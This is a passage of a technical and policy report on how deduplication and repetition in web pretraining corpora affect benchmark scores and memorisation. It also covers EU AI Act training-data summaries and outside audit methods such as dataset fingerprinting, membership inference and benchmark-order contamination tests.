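The overlap can also make deduplication look harmful. On validation documents with copies in the original C4, the deduplicated models had higher perplexity than the original model, which had memorised more of them. On unique documents, models with 110 million parameters did about equally well whether or not their training data was deduplicated. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated passages lowered the large model's perplexity by almost 3 points, while the small models' perplexity varied by about 1 point between runs.

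The 2021 results therefore showed no drawback to deduplication, but Lee and colleagues did not test its effect on benchmarks, and they pointed out some possible drawbacks. Deduplication might hurt a model that has to answer trivia questions from memory. It could also delete a quotation's attribution, if that attribution repeats across many pages, and leave the quotation.

### Why removing more can lower scores

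The FineWeb team began by assuming that more deduplication would always be better. Penedo and colleagues worked through 96 Common Crawl snapshots from the newest to the oldest, and deleted every document that had a near-duplicate in the same snapshot or a newer one. By the time they reached the oldest snapshots, this removed about 90% of the text. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, and compared the results by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version:

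| Version | Tokens left | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 36 trillion | Low |
| Across all snapshots | 4 trillion | Barely higher, far below RefinedWeb |
| Within each snapshot | 20 trillion | Equal to RefinedWeb |

To see what had gone wrong, they looked at a snapshot from late 2013. Deduplication across snapshots had left 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on that text and another on the 31 billion tokens they had kept. The model trained on the removed text did better. The researchers read samples and found more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting in the text they had kept.

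Newer copies of the removed pages remained in the corpus, but the proportion of good text to bad fell. Suppose a corpus has 100 good articles that each stay online for 20 snapshots, and 1,000 spam pages that each appear in one. With one copy per snapshot, the good articles make up 2,000 of 3,000 documents, or 67%. After deduplication across snapshots, they make up 100 of 1,100, or 9%.

Penedo and colleagues also tried lighter ways of removing copies across snapshots, starting from the 20-trillion-token version. They tried keeping one document per URL, one copy of each line, or one copy of each run of three lines, and all of these lowered the scores. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 does harm. In its own account of the project, Hugging Face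 adds that better filters might shrink this effect by removing the low-quality pages directly.

A later experiment separates the value of frequently copied pages from the effect of repeating them. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, chose 138 billion tokens from the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline in several ways, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each selection. They tested the models on 22 tasks and on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%:

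| How they chose the documents | Repetition in the selection | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | Heavy | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Deduplicate everything, then choose at random | None or very little | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Choose at random | Very little | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document that had seven or more | None or very little | 45.8 | 40.0 |

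Repetition itself was harmful, since the first selection did by far the worst. But documents with many copies were better than average. Random choice is more likely to pick them because each copy is another chance of selection, and the last selection contains only such documents. A developer can therefore judge a document by its number of copies and still train on it only once. However, the last method discards over 96% of the documents, so the developer needs to start with far more data than they plan to use.

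The size of the gap depends partly on the deduplication software. With the Zyda-2 team's deduplicated version of DCLM-Baseline, the score on the 22 tasks was 43.6 instead of 41.7, still below the score with randomly chosen data. A 12-billion-parameter model also scored lower with deduplicated data (53.3) than with randomly chosen data (55.0).

### Which copies to keep

Quality may rise with the first few copies and fall at very high counts. This would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict: that copied documents are better, and the Zyda-2 team's observation that the most repeated documents in DCLM-Baseline are mostly boilerplate. Similarly, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* that the most frequent passages were mainly templates, menus and copyright notices, while passages with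 only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

They therefore designed a rule that keeps several copies of moderately repeated passages but only one of very common ones. It imitates a side effect of deduplicating a corpus in separate parts. Suppose *C* copies of a passage fall at random into *N* parts, and a program deletes every copy that shares a part with another. A copy survives if none of the other *C* − 1 is in its part, so the expected number of survivors is

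$$g(C) = C\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

Wang and colleagues count copies across the whole corpus and use this formula to set a limit, with *N* = 33.3. They lower the limit for longer passages, until it reaches one copy at 512 characters. For a 100-character sentence, the limit is 7 copies if the corpus has 10, 11 if it has 33, and 1 if it has 200.

They tested the rule on a version of FineWeb-Edu, training a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, on 295 billion tokens from each version:

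| Deduplication | Tokens left | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| Near-duplicate documents | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| Also all but one copy of each passage | 0.80 trillion | 52.14 |
| Also repeated strings, searched in separate parts | 0.94 trillion | 52.79 |
| Also passages above the limit | 0.91 trillion | 52.90 |

Removing five-sixths of the text by comparing whole documents slightly lowered the score, but removing repeated passages raised it by more than that drop. The graded limit did better than keeping one copy of everything, but its lead over the ordinary string search is only 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Since the graded limit leaves a single copy of most long passages, it should also reduce verbatim copying, but Wang and colleagues did not measure memorisation.

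*CuraWeb* (2026) provides evidence for removing more duplicates. When its developers replaced semantic deduplication with exact deduplication, benchmark scores fell. They attribute the drop to repeated templates. This result fits the others if most of what semantic deduplication removed was boilerplate.

### What one copy per snapshot leaves behind

Under FineWeb's deduplication policy, a page that never changes can appear in the corpus up to 96 times. In 15 trillion tokens, that is 6.4 copies per trillion, about the same frequency as a text that appears three times in the larger Hubble corpus. Hubble's models memorised little at that frequency.

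Quality filtering can undo this dilution. A classifier gives identical texts the same score, so it keeps or drops all 96 copies together. If it keeps them in FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, there are 74 copies per trillion tokens, equivalent to 37 copies in the larger Hubble corpus. Hubble's eight-billion-parameter model showed clear traces of passages that appeared only 16 times. Few pages will have appeared unchanged in every snapshot, so this is an extreme case, but it shows why an audit of the unfiltered corpus can understate the risk.

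Adding more crawl snapshots also increases repetition. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a small version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as much crawl data.

FineWeb's benchmark comparison would have missed most of the harm from these copies, because the test models saw only 350 billion of 20 trillion tokens, or 1.75%. At that rate, a page with 96 copies would have appeared in their training data fewer than twice on average. The models benefited from having more good pages without much repetition, but a developer who trains on the whole corpus gets the repetition too.

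### Repeating a small amount of text many times

Several experiments measure the harm from repetition directly. For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of different sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once, and the other 10% came from a small set of text that appeared many times. They varied the size of that set, using, for example, 1% of the training tokens repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

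Repetition did the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was 0.1% of the data repeated about 100 times, which made it predict new text nearly as badly as a 340-million-parameter model. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a set of this size is small enough for the model to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses up much of the model's capacity. The damage peaked at about the point where the model could predict the repeated text almost perfectly.

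Repetition did even more damage to models' ability to copy text from the prompt. The researchers tested this by measuring how well models predicted the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* when it appeared 11 times in a row. When 3% of training tokens were repeated, some models did only as well on this test as ordinary models a third of their size, although they were no worse at general prediction than ordinary models about 13% smaller.

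Because every model in that study saw the same number of tokens, the large ones had much less data per parameter than the small ones. For *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky and colleagues scaled the data with the model and again made repeated documents 10% of the tokens. They expressed the harm as wasted compute, by estimating how much less computing a model without repetition would need to predict new text equally well:

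| Parameters | Worst number of repeats | Tokens in the repeated set | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | about 50,000 | 19% |
| 344 million | about 155 | about 4.5 million | 33% |

Across all the runs, the worst setting raised the loss by only 1% to 4%. Loss falls very slowly as compute increases, so even this small rise corresponds to a lot of wasted compute. The exact percentages of wasted compute are uncertain because the conversion from loss to compute relies on a curve fitted to six models.

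The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters *N*:

$$R_{\text{worst}} \approx 2.31 \times 10^{10} \times N^{-0.96}$$

The formula gives about eight repeats for a seven-billion-parameter model, but less than one for a 70-billion-parameter model. The second result is meaningless, so the formula can't hold at every scale. Chudnovsky and colleagues treat it as evidence of a trend, not as a way to predict the exact number for very large models. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that the penalty for repetition is steeper for larger models and grows faster than the number of repeats.

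Beyond the worst point, the model's predictions of new text partly recover because the repeated set is now tiny. The model has presumably still memorised that set, so good performance on new text doesn't show that a model has memorised no training data.

### Why repeating good documents can still help

DCLM-Baseline consists of the tenth of a RefinedWeb-style corpus that a classifier scored highest. Fang and colleagues found that ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text gave better benchmark results than one pass over ten times as much text from the larger corpus. To get this result they had to increase weight decay. The table gives the average score on the 22 tasks, where 1 is perfect, for models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens in total:

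| Passes over the data | Standard weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

Fresh text was always better than repeated text of the same quality. Two passes over the same text did almost no harm, and stronger weight decay greatly reduced the harm from ten passes.

These results are compatible with the harm that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured. In their experiment, the repeated documents were no better than the rest, so each repeat replaced an equally good new document. In the comparison with the larger corpus, repeats mostly replaced text that the classifier had ranked lower. Repeating a document is worthwhile if the model would learn less from the page that would replace it. The number of repeats also differed greatly, with at most 10 in one experiment and 155 at the worst point for the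 largest model in the other.

Developers now often remove duplicates first and then add repetition back deliberately. The *Olmo 3* team deduplicated its web pages aggressively so that it could repeat only documents it had chosen, even though it regarded a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality. It also repeated no category of data more than roughly four to seven times. *K2-V2* (2025) removed near-duplicates across 99 snapshots, mainly to control later repetition.

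Repeating data a few times may barely lower benchmark scores but have a larger effect in increasing memorisation. In a model with 117 million parameters, Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled how often the model reproduced training sequences. If that pattern continued, ten passes would multiply copying by almost 40. The model is too small for the exact figure to be reliable, but Fang and colleagues did not test for memorisation, so their results can't rule out a large increase. Stronger weight decay might offset some of the increase by making the model forget earlier text sooner.

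### Removing, diluting and reordering

Of the ways to reduce memorisation, removing duplicates has the best evidence, because researchers have trained models on corpora with and without duplicates. Models memorise less of the repeated text after deduplication, but the usual methods miss many altered copies, from which a model can still learn a passage. These methods also keep one copy of everything. Lee and colleagues note that deduplication is no substitute for removing passwords and medical records, which should not be in a corpus at all. A benchmark question that occurs once also stays in the corpus unless the developer finds and removes it.

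Diluting copies in a larger corpus reduced memorisation in the Hubble experiments. Dilution avoids the risk of deleting the wrong pages, but the developer has to pay to train on the additional text. It doesn't help if the new text contains more copies of the same pages, and a later filter can reverse it, as the FineWeb-Edu calculation shows. It also doesn't protect text that the developer repeats on purpose or uses in a short final stage of training.

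A developer could reduce memorisation by putting the riskiest text in the first quarter of training, since Hubble's one-billion-parameter models had forgotten text that appeared only there. This reordering might lower benchmark scores only slightly. When Fang and colleagues moved the better tenth of the training data to the end of a run, the average score was 41.0, compared with 41.3 when they mixed it in throughout. However, they did not test moving risky text to the beginning.

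Common practice also works against this approach. The *Olmo 3* team saves valuable but small sources for a later stage, because they would have little influence among trillions of other tokens. That is also when Hubble's models memorised most. Larger models may forget less than Hubble's did, and later fine-tuning has brought back the effect of test questions that models seemed to have forgotten. Reordering helps even less if a developer makes ten passes over the data in the same order, because the model sees even the earliest text again with only a tenth of training left.

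## What can outsiders learn when the corpus is not published?

Outsiders can run the audits described so far only on published corpora, such as the Allen Institute for AI's data for Olmo 3, Hugging Face's FineWeb, and Common Corpus from the French company Pleias. The developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI, keep their corpora private, although several release the weights of some models.

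A model's weights contain no URLs to count or documents to compare. Knowing that a developer used Common Crawl doesn't help much either, because the number of copies of a page depends on how the developer processed the data. For example, a page that never changed could have up to 96 copies in FineWeb, but would have only one if the team had deduplicated across all the snapshots.

### What European law requires

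Under the EU's AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has to publish a summary of its training content, even if it releases the model openly. The mandatory form is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). These are the parts that matter most to an audit of text:

| Subject | What the developer has to state |
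|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | The name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type |
| Websites crawled by or for the developer | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Exact mix of sources | Nothing |

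Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

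A California law, AB 2013, also requires summaries, but only high-level ones. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that xAI is challenging the law and that an appeals court had not ruled by late November. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such laws leave the practices and standards behind the datasets hidden. For an audit, the most important of these are the filters and deduplication settings.

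### What a list of domain names would show

A large company that had crawled C4 itself would have to list about 1.6 million of the dataset's 15.7 million domains. A small company would have to list only 1,000, which contain 8% of the tokens.

The form doesn't require the company to report how much text came from each domain, so even a full list would not show how concentrated the corpus is. If the company listed the domains in order of size, an outsider's estimate of their shares could still be far off. For example, assuming that size is inversely proportional to rank gives the top 1,000 of 15.7 million domains about 44% of the text, but their actual share in C4 is 8%.

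A list of websites ranked by how much text each supplied would not show how much of that text was duplicated. It also would not show how much two datasets overlap, because two developers can crawl the same websites and collect different pages.

A publisher that finds its domain on the list learns that the developer crawled its website and used some of the content. A domain's absence is much weaker evidence that its content wasn't used. The website may fall outside the top 10%, or the developer may have obtained its text from other websites that republished it or from Common Crawl. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes all its web text from there doesn't have to list any domains. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they crawled an unlisted domain.

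It is also unclear how to measure size for the ranking, and whether to rank text, images and video separately (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*). If a developer ranked everything together by file size, a two-megabyte photograph would count as much as about four novels.

The form also specifies that names contain only the top-level and second-level domain, as in "example.com". This merges all the blogs on a hosting platform into one entry and, read literally, would also shorten ox.ac.uk to ac.uk.

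### What developers have published

Most of the large developers did not follow the rule for its first year. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

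By early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 public summaries of training data and 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. Many of the summaries from large developers are vague. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those that used Common Crawl had not said which version.

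OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, has the same gaps. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names Common Crawl without listing any snapshots. It fills the field for domain names with only kinds of website, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. The stated crawling period begins in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so the earliest pages probably came from someone else's crawl.

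This doesn't meet the form's requirement for a list of actual domain names, which the form illustrates with an example. OpenAI could point out that the Commission's notice also describes the list as a summary in "narrative form", and the AI Office will have to decide. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form.

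The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the one for Pleias's newest models got an A+ for both. These are the researchers' own grades, not legal findings, and a high grade doesn't always mean the developer listed its domains. In the January assessment, the summaries for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Swiss model Apertus got full marks for transparency about crawling, apparently because their developers had not crawled any websites. The developers used public datasets, which outsiders can download and audit directly.

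### Dataset fingerprints

An outsider can also look for traces of the corpus in the model's output. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, first tested whether a small language model could tell which dataset a piece of text came from. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 160 million tokens from each dataset, then tested it on 8,192 unseen texts from each:

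| Datasets to tell apart | Accuracy from guessing | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C4, FineWeb | 50% | 87.4% |
| C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb | 33.3% | 74.8% |
| The same three, Dolma's web pages, RedPajama-V2 | 20% | 60.7% |
| RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu | 33.3% | 89.8% |

All these datasets consist of web pages from Common Crawl, and people find them hard to tell apart. Two machine-learning researchers who tried to separate C4 from FineWeb were right only 63% of the time.

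The classifier relies partly on formatting. The software that extracted the text for DCLM-Baseline, for example, often put blank lines between sentences. When the researchers removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting from C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. A simpler classifier that used only word counts still reached 63.5%, so the datasets also differ in vocabulary.

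A classifier can accurately tell two datasets apart even if they share much of their text. If two teams extracted the same pages with different software, a classifier might separate their datasets almost perfectly although every page was in both.

These differences also appear in the text that models generate. Mansour and Heckel generated text from a single starting token with three models, each trained on one of the datasets in the table's last row. The classifier, trained only on the original datasets, identified the correct dataset for 89.2% of the generated texts, which is almost as high as its accuracy on the datasets themselves.

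A classifier that assigns texts to their likely sources can be used to estimate the mix of sources in a model's training data from text the model generates. Researchers tested this on 2,048 texts from each of two 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on known mixes of SlimPajama's sources. For most sources, the share of texts the classifier assigned was close to the source's true share of the training mix. For a model trained only on books, code, Wikipedia and Common Crawl pages, it assigned almost nothing to arXiv or Stack Exchange, but it labelled some of the Common Crawl text as C4.

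An auditor could correct for such errors by measuring them on text of known origin. Suppose a corpus has only two sources, and the classifier labels 80% of C4 texts and 10% of other Common Crawl texts as C4. If it labels 20% of a model's output as C4, the true share *c* satisfies

$$0.8c + 0.1(1-c) = 0.2$$

which gives *c* = 14%. This assumes that the model's output resembles its training data closely enough for the error rates to stay the same.

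The method works only if the auditor has samples of every likely source, and it can't identify individual websites or count copies. Mansour and Heckel also warn that it works poorly on datasets that combine the same sources in different proportions. Most commercial models also pose a problem because they are chat assistants, which respond to a single token with a greeting instead of random text.

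For chat models, the researchers compared answers to the same questions. On questions from OpenHermes, a public training set for assistants, the small classifier could barely tell DeepSeek-V3's answers from GPT-4o's and was wrong 48.7% of the time. A much larger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained its model on GPT-4o's answers. When Mansour and Heckel trained a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers, the larger classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This shows that training on another model's answers can make the two models harder to distinguish, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek did this.

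### Membership inference without the corpus

Membership inference seems better suited to a publisher who wants to know whether a model was trained on one particular text, but a fair comparison is hard to find. Outsiders often compare older texts, which the model has probably seen, with texts published after its training data ends. The newer texts mention new people and events, so a model should find them harder to predict even if it never saw the older ones. A program that only looked for recent dates might separate the two groups just as well without using the model.

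Differences in style cause the same problem. If an outsider took the seen texts from FineWeb and the unseen ones from C4, the fingerprint classifier could sort them with 87% accuracy, although it uses no information about the model under test. Outsiders can check for this by training a classifier on the texts alone. If it can separate the groups, a high membership score isn't good evidence that the model trained on either.

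In fair comparisons, the test usually fails on text that occurs only once. Even the attack by Hayes and colleagues did little better than guessing on a billion-parameter model, and it relied on reference models that an outsider without the corpus can't easily train. The Hubble experiments showed that heavily repeated text is much easier to detect, so a negative result is more informative for such text than for an ordinary web page.

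A publisher can create a fair comparison by generating 1,000 random codes, choosing one at random and putting it on its website. A later model that wasn't trained on the published code would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than all the others. The publisher would probably have to repeat the code on many pages for a model to learn it, and deduplication might remove most of the copies. The publisher also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to the codes, which many commercial services don't provide.

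### Testing the order of a benchmark

To test for benchmark contamination, an outsider can make a fair comparison without planting anything. Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed such a test in 2023. It relies on the fact that the order of questions in many benchmark files is arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more likely than any other:

1. Join the questions in their published order and compute the probability the model gives to the whole text.
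2. Shuffle the questions and compute it again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count how many shuffled versions are at least as probable as the published one.

If *m* of *n* shuffled versions pass step 4, the probability of such a good result by luck is at most

$$p = \frac{m+1}{n+1}$$

If none of 99 shuffles matches the published order's score, *p* is 1%. Difficult or unusual questions don't distort the result, because every version contains the same questions.

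The test fails if the questions are in a meaningful order. For example, if questions about the same passage are next to each other, the auditor has to keep them together and shuffle the passages. An auditor who checks 100 clean benchmarks at the 1% significance level should expect about one false alarm.

A correct positive result shows that the model learned something about the order of the file, but not how many copies the corpus contained or how much they raised the model's score. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the test can't detect questions that appear separately on quiz pages, or reworded questions like those in Olmo 3's data. It would also miss a file that a developer had split into single questions and shuffled before training, even though the model had seen every answer.

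### What to ask of an auditor with access

None of these methods gives the number of copies of a text. Extraction can prove that a model memorised a book, but not how many times the book was in the corpus. A developer could instead let an independent auditor examine the corpus in private and publish figures such as these:

| Subject | What the auditor should report |
|---|---|
| Training mix | Tokens in each stage of training, and how often the developer repeated each source |
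| Sources | Shares by documents and by tokens, grouped by host, registrable domain and owner, for each language |
| Copies | For each source, the share of text above stated numbers of copies per trillion tokens, with altered copies counted separately |
| Overlap | The share of the corpus found in each major public corpus, and the reverse |
| Benchmarks | The share of questions found with answers, without answers and in other words |
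| Memorisation | Extraction rates for random passages and for passages with different numbers of copies |

The copy thresholds could come from Hubble. Its larger model showed clear traces of passages repeated about 30 times per trillion tokens, and its smaller model had unmistakably learned passages repeated about 500 times per trillion. The thresholds may need to be lower for larger commercial models.

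The auditor should count copies across the whole final training mix and report each figure with its matching rule and an error rate from a sample checked by hand.

Developers may object that the sizes of their sources are trade secrets, which the Commission's form also protects. An auditor could still publish the share of each source's text that is heavily repeated without revealing the source's size. The auditor could also run a search service where publishers could submit an article and learn how many copies of its passages are in the corpus. A compressed index like the one Xu and colleagues built would take less than half as much storage as the corpus.
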